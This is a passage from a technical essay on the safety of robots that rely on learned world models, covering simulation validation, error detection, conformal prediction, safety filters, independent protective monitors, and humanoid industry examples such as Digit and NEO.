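
The calculation covers only the situations that engineers included. The simulated probability may also be wrong, for instance if the model usually shows the child stopping in time.

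### When simulated results could count as evidence

The problems described above suggest what a manufacturer would have to provide before a regulator could rely on simulated tests.

It would need to show that the model reproduces real accidents. Engineers could take recordings of incidents that the developers had kept out of the training data, start the model a few seconds before each incident, and give it the robot's recorded movements. In the shelf example, the model would reproduce only about one dangerous contact in ten, which would reveal the error. Engineers should also include near misses, because otherwise a model that predicted a collision every time would get a perfect score.

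The number of incidents limits what this test can prove. If the model reproduced 50 out of 50 recorded accidents, the zero-failure rule would support a claim that it misses fewer than 6% of similar accidents. Robot makers may have few such recordings. Zhang and colleagues recommend monitoring and incident reporting after deployment, which would gradually supply more.

The manufacturer should also state where the simulation is valid. The Veo results, for example, support ranking policies for moving objects around a table in eight-second trials, but not a claim about a robot that carries hot soup through a crowded room. The statement should cover the robot and its cameras, the tasks, the objects, trial length and how people behave. It should also say whether the model is valid for ranking policies or for estimating rates.

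Evidence from one platform may not apply to another. Jin and colleagues found only a weak relationship between success in RoboTwin and success on a real robot, and several world models that had some success in simulation had almost none in reality. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that good simulation results will transfer to a real robot. However, the tasks differed and the samples were small, so the result doesn't show that simulation is useless.

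Someone other than the developer should choose the test conditions. Zhang and colleagues want someone independent to run the evaluation as well as define its conditions. They warn that the most useful simulator for a product is often the vendor's own, because it uses private details of the sensors and known faults. A buyer may then be unable to tell a robust system from one that works only in the conditions the vendor selected. With access to the simulator, an independent tester could add situations the developer left out, such as a kneeling worker or a child behind a counter.

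#### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Finally, real trials can correct the simulator's average error. Engineers run a small number of trials both in reality and in simulation, from the same starting scenes, and add the average difference to the simulated result:

corrected rate = simulated rate in many trials + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 separate paired trials, the real robot succeeds 62 times and the simulated one 71 times, so the simulated success rate is 9 percentage points too high. Subtracting 9 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 61%.

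The corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the real trials alone. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in 15 of the 100 pairs, its standard error is about 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 points for the 100 real trials. Without the simulator, the engineers would need about 160 real trials to get the same precision. The benefit would disappear if real and simulated outcomes were unrelated.

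The same correction doesn't work directly for rare injuries. If a dangerous contact happens once in 12 million attempts, 100 paired trials would almost certainly contain none, so they couldn't show whether the simulated injury rate was too low.

Engineers can still check the probability of injury in a particular situation if they can create it deliberately. For the running child, they could use a child-sized dummy on a moving platform. With a hundred runs, they could easily distinguish a contact rate of 2% from one of 20%. The dummy would have to move as children do, and engineers would still have to observe real homes to establish that the situation occurs once every 1,000 hours.

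## Detecting when a prediction is likely to be wrong

A robot can tolerate a fallible world model if a detector flags the wrong predictions in time for the robot to slow down, stop or choose a safer movement. The danger then comes from the errors that the detector misses:

undetected errors per encounter = model's error rate × share of its errors that the detector misses

Suppose the robot that meets someone once a minute has a model that makes a dangerous error in one encounter in 1,000. With an independent protective layer, the limit was one dangerous error in 60,000 encounters, so the detector may miss at most one error in 60. Without that layer, it may miss at most one error in 60,000. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the detector, because one that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of these encounters.

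Under the zero-failure rule, engineers must observe about 180 errors, and the detector must flag all of them, to show that it misses fewer than one in 60. The robot would need 180,000 ordinary encounters to produce that many errors. Engineers can save time by using dummies to provoke errors, as in the earlier example of the running child, if those errors resemble the ones that occur in use.

A robot also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm, and a humanoid can't always stop safely. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor that warns an operator when stopping may be unsafe, for instance because people are standing around the robot, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something.

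### Disagreement among several models

One way to detect errors is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same recordings, each from different random starting values. The networks learn to make similar predictions for situations with many recordings and different predictions for situations with few, so disagreement between them is a warning that a prediction may be wrong.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use five small networks for their robot-arm tasks. Each predicts the next latent state as a probability distribution. They compute

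u = H(average of the five distributions) − average of the five values of H

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks give a falling block the same wide range of landing places, averaging them adds no spread and u is zero. The uncertainty then comes from chance (aleatoric uncertainty). If three networks firmly predict that the block falls left and two that it falls right, the average is much more spread out than any single prediction, and u is high. This indicates a lack of training data (epistemic uncertainty).

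Ensemble disagreement can't reveal an error when all the networks lack the same training data and make similar predictions where it is missing. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery patch that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among the five networks stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A sixth network trained on the same drives would probably have agreed with the others.

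The networks can also share a faulty input. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) explains that the later stages of a world model amplify errors from earlier stages, such as the encoder. If the encoder leaves out a cable, five predictors that share its output will all miss the cable, so comparing their predictions won't reveal the omission.

Long rollouts also make measured uncertainty less reliable. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts from the design behind Dreamer, a widely used family of latent world models, drift towards situations that are well covered in the training data. The networks agree about those situations, so the measured uncertainty falls while the prediction gets further from reality. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car drives into an area missing from the training data, and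 the model's next predicted image shows it back somewhere safe. They therefore measure disagreement about each step, instead of checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar.

### Learned confidence estimates

Large video models have billions of parameters, so running several copies takes a great deal of compute. An alternative is to train one model to estimate the chance that each of its predictions is correct. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the predictions are correct, so that about 90% of the predictions given 90% confidence are right.

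Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, add a small network to a video model that predicts the results of robot actions. For each small part of a generated frame, the network estimates the probability q that the prediction is within a chosen distance of the real recording. One version learns by minimising the Brier score,

(q − y)²

where y is 1 if that part is accurate and 0 if it isn't. If parts of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30.

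On recordings of a small robot arm, the estimates had low average calibration error. The network marked as uncertain both a green object that appeared from nowhere in the gripper and the areas hidden behind the arm. But the correlation between confidence and error was only −0.37 for one version and −0.17 for the most flexible one, so confidence only roughly indicated which parts were wrong. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real robot movements with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or grippers. In the examples they show, the uncertain areas match the visible faults. But the theoretical guarantee of calibration doesn't cover such conditions, and the method can lose track of uncertain areas in longer videos.

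A model's confidence can be well calibrated without helping to detect wrong predictions. A model that is right in 99.9% of encounters and reports 99.9% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no lower in the one encounter in 1,000 that it gets wrong.

A single uncertainty score for a whole video has a similar weakness. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) introduces such a score and finds that videos with higher uncertainty tend to be less accurate. But the score doesn't show which part of the video is uncertain, so a robot near people couldn't use it to distinguish uncertainty about the wallpaper from uncertainty about someone's hand.

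Developers could also generate many videos from the same starting picture and use the variety of outcomes to measure uncertainty. *CaliBench* (2026) tested whether that variety is realistic by having six video models each generate 32 videos of each of nine scenes, such as a roulette wheel. The models kept producing a few of the possible outcomes instead of the true spread. So if a model shows a person turning left in all 32 videos, we can't conclude that the person is unlikely to turn right.

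### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

A third approach compares the current situation with the training data. Engineers can model how common each latent state is in that data, then raise an alarm when the current state is too rare. This needs no examples of failure, but it detects unfamiliar situations rather than wrong predictions. A new tablecloth may trigger an alarm even though the robot can still move the cup correctly, while a cup that looks familiar but is filled with lead may not trigger one.

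Seo and colleagues compared several such tests on a simulated car that had to avoid an area missing from its training data. They built a safety controller with each test. The car stayed safe in 64% of drives when the test used only the latent state, 77% when it used the state and action together, and 97% when it used ensemble disagreement. The state-only test probably did worst because the world model tends to predict a familiar-looking result even for an unfamiliar action.

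*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a world model for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. The model learns from normal operation, and its uncertainty rises when it receives the abnormal inputs associated with failures. This rise can reveal that a cable has slipped, but the failure may already have begun by then.

*MEND* (2026) flags which parts of a predicted latent state are suspicious. A robot can then adjust those parts until they resemble valid states, or save the prediction for retraining. The adjustment makes the prediction more plausible but doesn't show that it is correct. For a protective stop, it would be safer to treat the original flag as an alarm than to rely on the adjusted prediction.

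### Conformal prediction

Each of these methods produces a score, and engineers still have to decide which score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from data and comes with a statistical guarantee. It can also put a margin of error around a forecast, such as a world model's prediction of where a worker's hand will be in half a second.

1. The engineers choose an acceptable miss rate α, say 5%.
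2. They collect n examples that they didn't use for training, say 99, and measure the distance between the predicted and actual hand position in each.
3. They sort the distances from smallest to largest and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is the 95th, say 18 centimetres. Call it q.
4. For each new forecast, the robot treats every point within 18 centimetres of the predicted position as a place where the hand might be.

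The guarantee is

P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. This works for any model, however inaccurate, but a less accurate model gets a wider margin, so the robot has to stay further away.

#### How many examples a strict guarantee needs

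The rank in step 3 can't be higher than n, since there are only n distances to choose from. This requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

With fewer examples, only an infinite margin satisfies the guarantee, which means that the hand could be anywhere. For the robot with an independent protective layer, α is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, and the engineers need about 60,000 examples, or 1,000 hours of recording at one encounter a minute. Without that layer, α is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and they need about 60 million examples, or a million hours of recording at the same rate.

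Even these numbers are optimistic. With the minimum number of examples, q is the largest error in the set, and that set may by chance contain no large errors. The formal guarantee is an average over all the sets the engineers might have collected. For the set they did collect, there is about a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above α. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/α examples, or 180,000 and 180 million, the same numbers as under the zero-failure rule, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the testing problem.

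Measuring forecast errors makes the evidence easier to collect, because every encounter produces an error in centimetres and nobody has to come close to injury. The robot can record its forecasts while a person or a simpler system controls its movements.

#### Which errors the guarantee covers

A guarantee may limit false alarms but not missed dangers. Seo and colleagues had no labelled examples of the unfamiliar situations they wanted to detect, so they set their alarm threshold using ordinary robot runs (30 for one task). This guarantees, with 90% probability, that at least 90% of the steps in a new ordinary run will fall below the threshold. The guarantee doesn't limit how many dangerous steps will also fall below it without raising an alarm.

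The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it can hold even if the system often misses people in a rare group, like the kneeling people in the earlier calculation. If one visitor in 200 is a small child, a system with a 1% miss rate could miss every child and still meet the guarantee.

Setting an error margin from calibration examples assumes that future cases will resemble those examples (statisticians call this exchangeability). The robot's own behaviour can break this assumption. Suppose engineers collect examples while the robot keeps its distance, then use the resulting margin to let it pass closer to people. Some people will jump back or hurry past, so the old errors will no longer describe the new situation. A planner causes a similar problem by choosing actions whose results the model overestimates. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that when a system intervenes, the robot can make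 recovery movements that the calibration data doesn't contain.

#### Ways to relax the assumptions

Engineers can calculate a separate margin for each group, such as children or kneeling workers. This fixes the averaging problem for groups they have thought of and can recognise, but each group needs its own 1/α examples. They can also collect new calibration data with the finished system in control, and repeat this after each change to the robot's behaviour.

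Another reply is adaptive conformal inference, which updates the margin during operation. After each prediction, the system checks whether the actual error was larger than the margin and adjusts its setting:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here miss is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how fast the system adapts. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next margin, and each success narrows it slightly. After T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

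(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

This holds even if conditions change or the robot influences them, which removes the main objection to the ordinary method. But the limit is loose at first. With λ = 0.05, the value Cao and Bansal use, and a very small α, it is about 21/T after T predictions. Reaching one in 60,000 takes about 1.3 million predictions. The margin also widens only after a miss, which is acceptable if a miss means a dropped block but not if it means an injury.

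### Safety filters that use a world model

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that look dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced filters that work on a world model's latent state. These filters can cover failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling a drink.

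The filter needs a classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled recordings, that is negative when latent state z shows a failure. From this, it learns a safety value:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), highest V that any action can reach in the next state}

If V is negative, the failure has already happened or no action can now prevent it. A vase that has tipped past its balance point has a negative V before it hits the floor. When the robot proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state. If V for that state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained to keep V as high as possible takes over.

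The filter learns V from the world model's rollouts, so if the model is too optimistic, the filter will be too. Seo and colleagues address this by treating a step as a failure whenever the ensemble's predictions disagree too much. If even the fallback action's outcome is too uncertain, the robot can halt and ask for help.

#### What uncertainty estimates changed

Seo and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 sequences of movements that had each made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 41 of the replays with the basic filter, but in 4 with the filter that included uncertainty. That filter replaced 19% of the actions, compared with 8% for the basic one.

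The improvement is too large to be chance, but with 50 replays the true failure rate could be between about 2% and 19%. The block arrangement was also nearly the same each time. Even if we count each collapse as a missed error, the filter missed about one in 12, while the detector at the start of this section could miss one in 60.

In a larger simulated test, the drawback was that some tasks went unfinished. The robot had to pull out the middle block of three from 1,000 different starting positions.

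| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Basic filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter with epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Filter with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last filter also reacts to uncertainty that comes from chance. It had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

#### Checking predictions against what happened

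Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the filter's threshold during operation, using how far the safety value differs from its training target. They call the result a soft guarantee and tested the method only in simulation. In Cao and Bansal's slippery-patch test, this difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because the safety value and its target both came from the same wrong model.

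Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one encoded from the next camera image. They use adaptive conformal inference to turn recent errors into a margin around the next prediction. The filter then bases its decision on the state with the lowest safety value within that margin. In the slippery-patch test, the error rose as soon as the car entered the patch, and the filter steered the car away in time.

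They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan toward a bin, counting a miss as a failure. The trials compared the new method and three other filters under three conditions, with 20 failed and 20 successful recordings for each combination. When the filters received camera images that were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the new method rescued twice as many of the failed throws as the best of the other three.

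The search raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step. For the robot in the earlier stopping example, the extra delay would add about 6 centimetres to the required distance.

The guarantee behind these results is weak. With the settings for the tomato test, there is at least a 75% probability that the prediction error will exceed the margin in no more than 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks over time. This guarantee applies only to the margin, and Cao and Bansal say that their method provides no formal guarantee of safety. The method also widens the margin only after a prediction has gone wrong.

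#### Dangers missing from the latent state

A filter can't react to something the latent state doesn't contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation can have the same latent state, so the filter must accept or reject both.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With an ordinary camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

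They then trained a world model to predict infrared pictures from ordinary ones. Using only the ordinary camera, its filter also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it did so earlier and at more varied temperatures because it still couldn't measure the heat.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

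Kim and colleagues used the 50 spills as calibration data for conformal prediction, with a target miss rate of 12%. In new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 7 of 50 attempts with each version of the filter, close to the target. To reach that rate, the camera-only version had to block any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more, while the version with touch used a threshold of 24%. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only version allowed the movement in only 9 of 50 trials, compared with 30 for the version with touch.

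## Protective functions that do not depend on the world model

A safety filter built on a world model inherits the model's mistakes. Designers can avoid this by adding a simpler protective system that doesn't use the model's predictions and that engineers can assess separately. If that system can always stop or limit the robot in time, the world model's mistakes cause delays rather than injuries, so the model doesn't have to meet the failure rate required of a protective stop.

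A protective system that does not depend on the world model works only if it measures the relevant hazard and has a safe response to it. It also must not fail for the same reason as the world model.

### Controller, monitor and fallback

Engineers call this design runtime assurance, or a simplex architecture. A controller, which can contain a world model or other learned software, proposes each movement. A monitor compares a few measurements, such as the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed or the contact force, with fixed limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, a fallback takes over, and the controller can't override it. The fallback is often a stop, but Stanford Law School also lists slowing down, asking a person for help and switching to a simpler controller.

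The monitor only has to detect that something is too close, which is much easier than the planner's task of finding a movement that will put the cup on the plate.

Take the robot from the earlier stopping example, which moves at 1 metre per second and has to keep 1.28 metres away from people.

1. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses the 1.28-metre limit. A laser scanner measures the distance from the time its light takes to return.
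2. After 0.1 seconds, the safety controller has processed the reading and orders a stop. The worker has walked 16 centimetres in that time and the arm has moved 10, which leaves 1.02 metres.
3. The arm brakes for 0.43 seconds. It moves another 21.5 centimetres while the worker walks another 69.
4. The arm comes to rest about 12 centimetres from the worker's measured position. This is the allowance for an outstretched hand and for measurement errors. The safety controller then cuts the power to the motors.

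This is a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power while the robot brakes and lose it afterwards. In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts the power immediately.

None of these steps uses the world model, so the arm would have stopped in the same place even if the model had predicted that the worker would turn away or had left the worker out of its forecast.

When a robot has to touch people, the monitor checks force instead of distance. Sensors in the joints, or the current in the motors, show when the arm is pushing against something unexpected. The monitor can react only after contact, so the arm has to move slowly enough not to cause harm before then. Suppose a hand trapped against a table gives way by 1 millimetre for every 75 newtons, and the monitor needs a hundredth of a second to react. At 250 millimetres a second, the arm travels 2.5 millimetres before the monitor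 reacts and presses with about 190 newtons, which is above the 140-newton limit in ISO/TS 15066. To stay below that limit, the arm would have to move at less than 187 millimetres a second, even if it could stop instantly once the monitor reacted.

Weak motors also help. Mint reports that the wheeled robots of Cobot, a Californian company, move at walking speed and don't have a shattering grip. But walking speed is several times the speed of the arm in this example, so such a robot would also have to avoid trapping anyone against a wall.

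### What the protection costs

The simplest protection is a fence, but fences take up floor space. The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that moves goods in factories and warehouses. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

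A monitor that stops the robot when someone comes too close reduces its working time. If this happens once a minute and each stop lasts ten seconds, the robot loses a sixth of its time. If the robot has to sit down and stand up again at each stop, and this takes 30 seconds, it loses half. In a quieter aisle, with one person every ten minutes, the losses would be about 2% and 5%.

An accurate world model is still useful in this design, because a robot that predicts where people will walk can plan around them and trigger the monitor less often. Erikk Cass of iMerit similarly argues, as Koetsier reports, that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decision-making.

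Designers can also make protective responses less disruptive by varying them with the person's distance. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, describes this for the new Digit 5 in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. If someone is farther away, the robot moves aside or waits. If the person comes very close, it can crouch into a sitting position. He contrasts this with a robot that shuts down and needs a restart.

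Limiting a robot's force and weight also makes it less useful. A robot too weak to hurt anyone may be unable to help someone out of a chair. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, weighs about 30 kilograms and can handle about 8 kilograms with each arm, according to the maker's figures repeated by Mchunu (2026) in *1X NEO Review (2026)*.

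### Hazards that distance and force monitors miss

In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids run baths, carry pots of coffee and bring residents water for their pills. They point out that a robot that acts correctly 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. A distance or force monitor would catch some of those mistakes, such as an arm swinging towards a resident's head. It would miss the hazards in the table below. The last column gives examples of separate checks that don't need a world model.

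| Hazard | Why distance and force limits miss it | Possible separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Bath water that is too hot | The robot may be far away when the resident gets in | A thermostatic valve on the tap |
| A spilled cup of hot coffee | The robot can hand it over gently and slowly | A lid, or a temperature sensor in the gripper |
| The wrong pills | The movement is the same as with the right pills | A barcode scan against the prescription |
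| A dropped box | The box can fall after the robot has stopped | A gripper that stays closed without power |

The infrared camera in Kim and colleagues' hotplate experiment was a check of this kind, since it measured heat that the ordinary camera couldn't detect. Engineers can assess a thermostatic valve much more easily than a neural network, and the valve works no matter how poorly the robot models the bath.

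Someone has to anticipate each hazard that these protective functions guard against. This is feasible for a robot that only carries plastic bins. But when 1X (2026) announced a world model for its NEO robot in January, it claimed that users could turn any request into a robot action. The world model generates a video of the task, and a second model translates the video into movements. The demonstrations included ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair. A robot can't brush hair from 1.28 metres away, so a distance monitor would have to allow contact with the head. A force monitor that allows a light touch with a brush would also allow one with a hot iron.

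The robot's learned software remains the main protection against any hazard that has no monitor of its own. A monitor that prevents every collision therefore relaxes the accuracy requirement only for collisions.

### Humanoids can fall when they stop

All of this assumes that the robot has a safe fallback, and for a two-legged humanoid, cutting the power isn't one.

The possible fall of a 129-kilogram robot such as Digit 5 releases a lot of energy. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the energy is

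129 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 1,140 joules

A 10-kilogram arm moving at 250 millimetres a second, the limit for Class I industrial robots in the draft of ISO 10218, has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. If the humanoid topples like a rigid rod, it can hit anyone within about 1.8 metres, its own height, and takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor from a five-degree lean. The 1.28 metres from the stopping example would therefore not be enough if stopping made the robot fall.

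Agility Robotics had this problem with earlier versions of Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that the third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop as functional safety. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell whenever communication with it failed. The company later installed a safety controller on the robot itself, which steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

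A category 1 stop helps when the fault is in the planner or the radio link, but it can't keep the robot upright if the battery or a knee motor has failed. Other designs deal with this case. Neura Robotics' humanoid tries to recover and, if it can't, collapses onto itself, which should reduce how far it falls outwards. Digit 5 can sit down before anyone gets too close, so it has less far to fall. NEO's low weight reduces the energy of a fall to about a quarter of Digit 5's.

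Some makers avoid legs. Dexmate puts its robots' battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and Mint quotes co-founder Yuzhe Qin as saying the robot "will not fall". Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. The disadvantage of wheels is that they can't climb stairs.

For a legged robot, the fallback itself can be complicated. A fixed arm needs only its brakes to stop safely, while a humanoid needs its leg motors, balance sensors and balance software to keep working. Suppose a robot has 12 leg joints, each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and any one failure can cause a fall. The joints alone then have a failure rate of

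12 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is above the PL d limit, before counting the sensors, battery or software. If a neural network controls the robot's balance, the fallback also relies on learned software, although not on the world model.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety. He found recent work on control systems that cope with hardware failures and falls, but also that research has been slow to adopt the key safety standards.

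### Protection in use and protection that companies have announced

#### Digit

Agility says its onboard controller and category 1 stop weren't enough to guarantee people's safety, so every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers. The protection these barriers provide doesn't depend on what the robot predicts.

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot it designed to work without barriers. The robot uses AI software and several sensors to detect people, and techAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers the robot's response if someone gets too close. The robot also signals with lights and sounds before it moves. Agility expects to offer early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. It also expects the robot to carry the CE mark required for sale in the EU.

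In an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility described safe work near people as a hard problem it had solved. Velagapudi is more cautious, describing the Nvidia computer in Digit 5 as part of a safety case that the company is still building.

#### Halos for Robotics

In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, which combines hardware, software and inspection services for robot safety. Agility was the first company to adopt it. The hardware, IGX Thor, runs AI software on its main processors and has a separate safety processor with its own power supply and clock. According to NVIDIA, one version of the software also divides the main computer into two isolated virtual machines, one for AI and one for safety functions. If the AI software crashes, the safety functions should keep running.

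Nvidia calls the safety processor "SIL 3 capable", which means a manufacturer could use it in a SIL 3 safety function. The rating doesn't apply to the finished robot, whose sensors, software and brakes also have to meet the SIL 3 requirement.

Nvidia says the base software is certified to automotive safety standards. For robots, its June announcement says only that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland is checking the hardware and software for "certification readiness". Nvidia's product page *Robotics Safety* calls the hardware "safety certifiable" in one place and "certified" in another, and refers customers to third-party documents for the exact scope.

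Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory, which will examine Digit's safety software before another body gives final certification. Manufacturers can take the laboratory's certificate to the certification body, according to All About Circuits. An American accreditation body has assessed the laboratory's competence and impartiality, but Nvidia still has a commercial interest in the products the laboratory inspects.

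#### NEO

Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reports that soft fabric covers nearly the whole NEO robot. NEO was still on pre-order in October, according to Mchunu. In April, 1X (2026) announced that it planned to ship the first robots to customers in 2026 and had sold more than 10,000 in advance.

The soft cover and low weight work without any software. They spread out and reduce the force of a collision but don't make every collision harmless. A 30-kilogram robot moving at its stated walking speed of 1.4 metres per second has about 29 joules of kinetic energy, almost 100 times as much as the Class I arm.

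1X employees can also operate NEO remotely. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that anything beyond the most basic tasks would need an operator. Remote control reduces the robot's reliance on its own forecasts, but an operator is slow to respond to hazards. If the operator takes one second to notice a child and react, NEO will walk 1.4 metres before it starts to slow down. Stanford Law School warns that a supervisor offers little protection if intervening in time is practically impossible.

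### What is known about accidents

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously injured or killed. This is weak evidence of a low injury rate, because it comes from the makers and many of the robots work behind barriers.

The same report mentions two recent mishaps, in which one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. It gives no cause for either, so it provides no basis for blaming a world model. A robot can kick a child while repeating a fixed dance routine, which requires no forecasting.

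Philenews' *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλωτσάει κατά λάθος μικρό παιδί (βίντεο)* describes a humanoid that kicked a small child in the stomach while dozens of children stood close by. The newspaper dates the video to Monday 2 June, which matches the calendar for 2025 but not 2026, so this may be an earlier accident. Regardless of why the robot kicked, a barrier or a working distance monitor could have kept the child out of reach.

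Conventional protection can also fail if people work around it. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes the 2018 death of a 63-year-old worker who had adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the robots to check the repair. During the third cycle, the worker entered the area of one robot, which struck the worker's head. A fence protects people only while they are outside it, so they also need protection when they have to go in.

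### Testing whether the monitor is independent

Both layers fail in Stanford Law School's pallet example because they share a camera. To find such shared causes of failure, engineers can list everything the controller and the monitor have in common, then deliberately create a fault in each shared part. They might cover a camera, freeze its picture or disconnect its power, and check that the robot still stops.

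Halos can keep the safety software running on a separate computer after the AI software crashes, but if both use the same camera, neither can detect a worker hidden behind a pallet. A blocked view is also harder to detect than a covered lens, because the camera still produces a sharp picture of the pallet.

Stanford Law School suggests adding sensors, making the robot more cautious when something blocks its view, or physically restricting the workspace. A cautious robot would treat the space behind the pallet as occupied. If someone could be standing half a metre away, the robot from the stopping example would have to slow to about 0.25 metres per second.

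Cameras outside the robot can provide the second view. In one of Nvidia's applications, fixed cameras set up a virtual fence around a trailer that an autonomous forklift is loading. The forklift works at full speed while nobody is inside the fence, and its safety functions start as soon as someone enters. The cameras also raise an alert when something blocks their view. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the design as a concept, a much earlier stage than certifying a working installation.

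A second viewpoint doesn't help if the controller and the monitor have the same gap in their training, because both could miss a kneeling worker. A laser scanner wouldn't share this weakness because it measures distance without needing to recognise what is there.

Communication between the controller and the monitor can also reduce the monitor's independence. Amit Goel of Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This could prevent unnecessary stops, for example when the controller identifies the object ahead as a pillar. But if the object is actually a person, the controller's mistake also keeps the monitor from stopping the robot. One safeguard is to let the monitor use the controller's information only to become more cautious.

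### Protective functions that still need learned perception

The table separates the source of each protection from its status in late 2026.

| Protective function | Does it need learned perception? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers around Digit | No | In use |
| Laser scanner that stops a fixed arm | No | Established technology |
| Digit's emergency stop | No, but the robot must keep its balance | In use |
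| NEO's soft cover and low weight | No | Customer shipments planned for 2026 |
| Digit 5's detection of people | Yes | Early access planned for 2027 |
| Halos' external cameras | Yes | Software in early access |

Most of the protection that would let humanoids work outside cages needs learned perception. In the McKinsey interview, Agility explains that a humanoid coming down an aisle first has to recognise that it is facing "a human, not a stone pillar". A laser scanner avoids this problem by making the robot stop for both, but a mobile robot that stopped for every pillar would get little done. Many scanners also measure only a flat slice of the room, so they can miss an arm reaching over a table.

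If a protective function uses a learned detector instead of the world model, the detector must meet the accuracy requirement. If Digit 5's detector were the only protection, it could make at most one dangerous error in 60 million encounters, the limit given earlier for a robot that meets someone once a minute. Detecting someone who is already there is easier than predicting what they will do, and the detector can combine several kinds of sensor.

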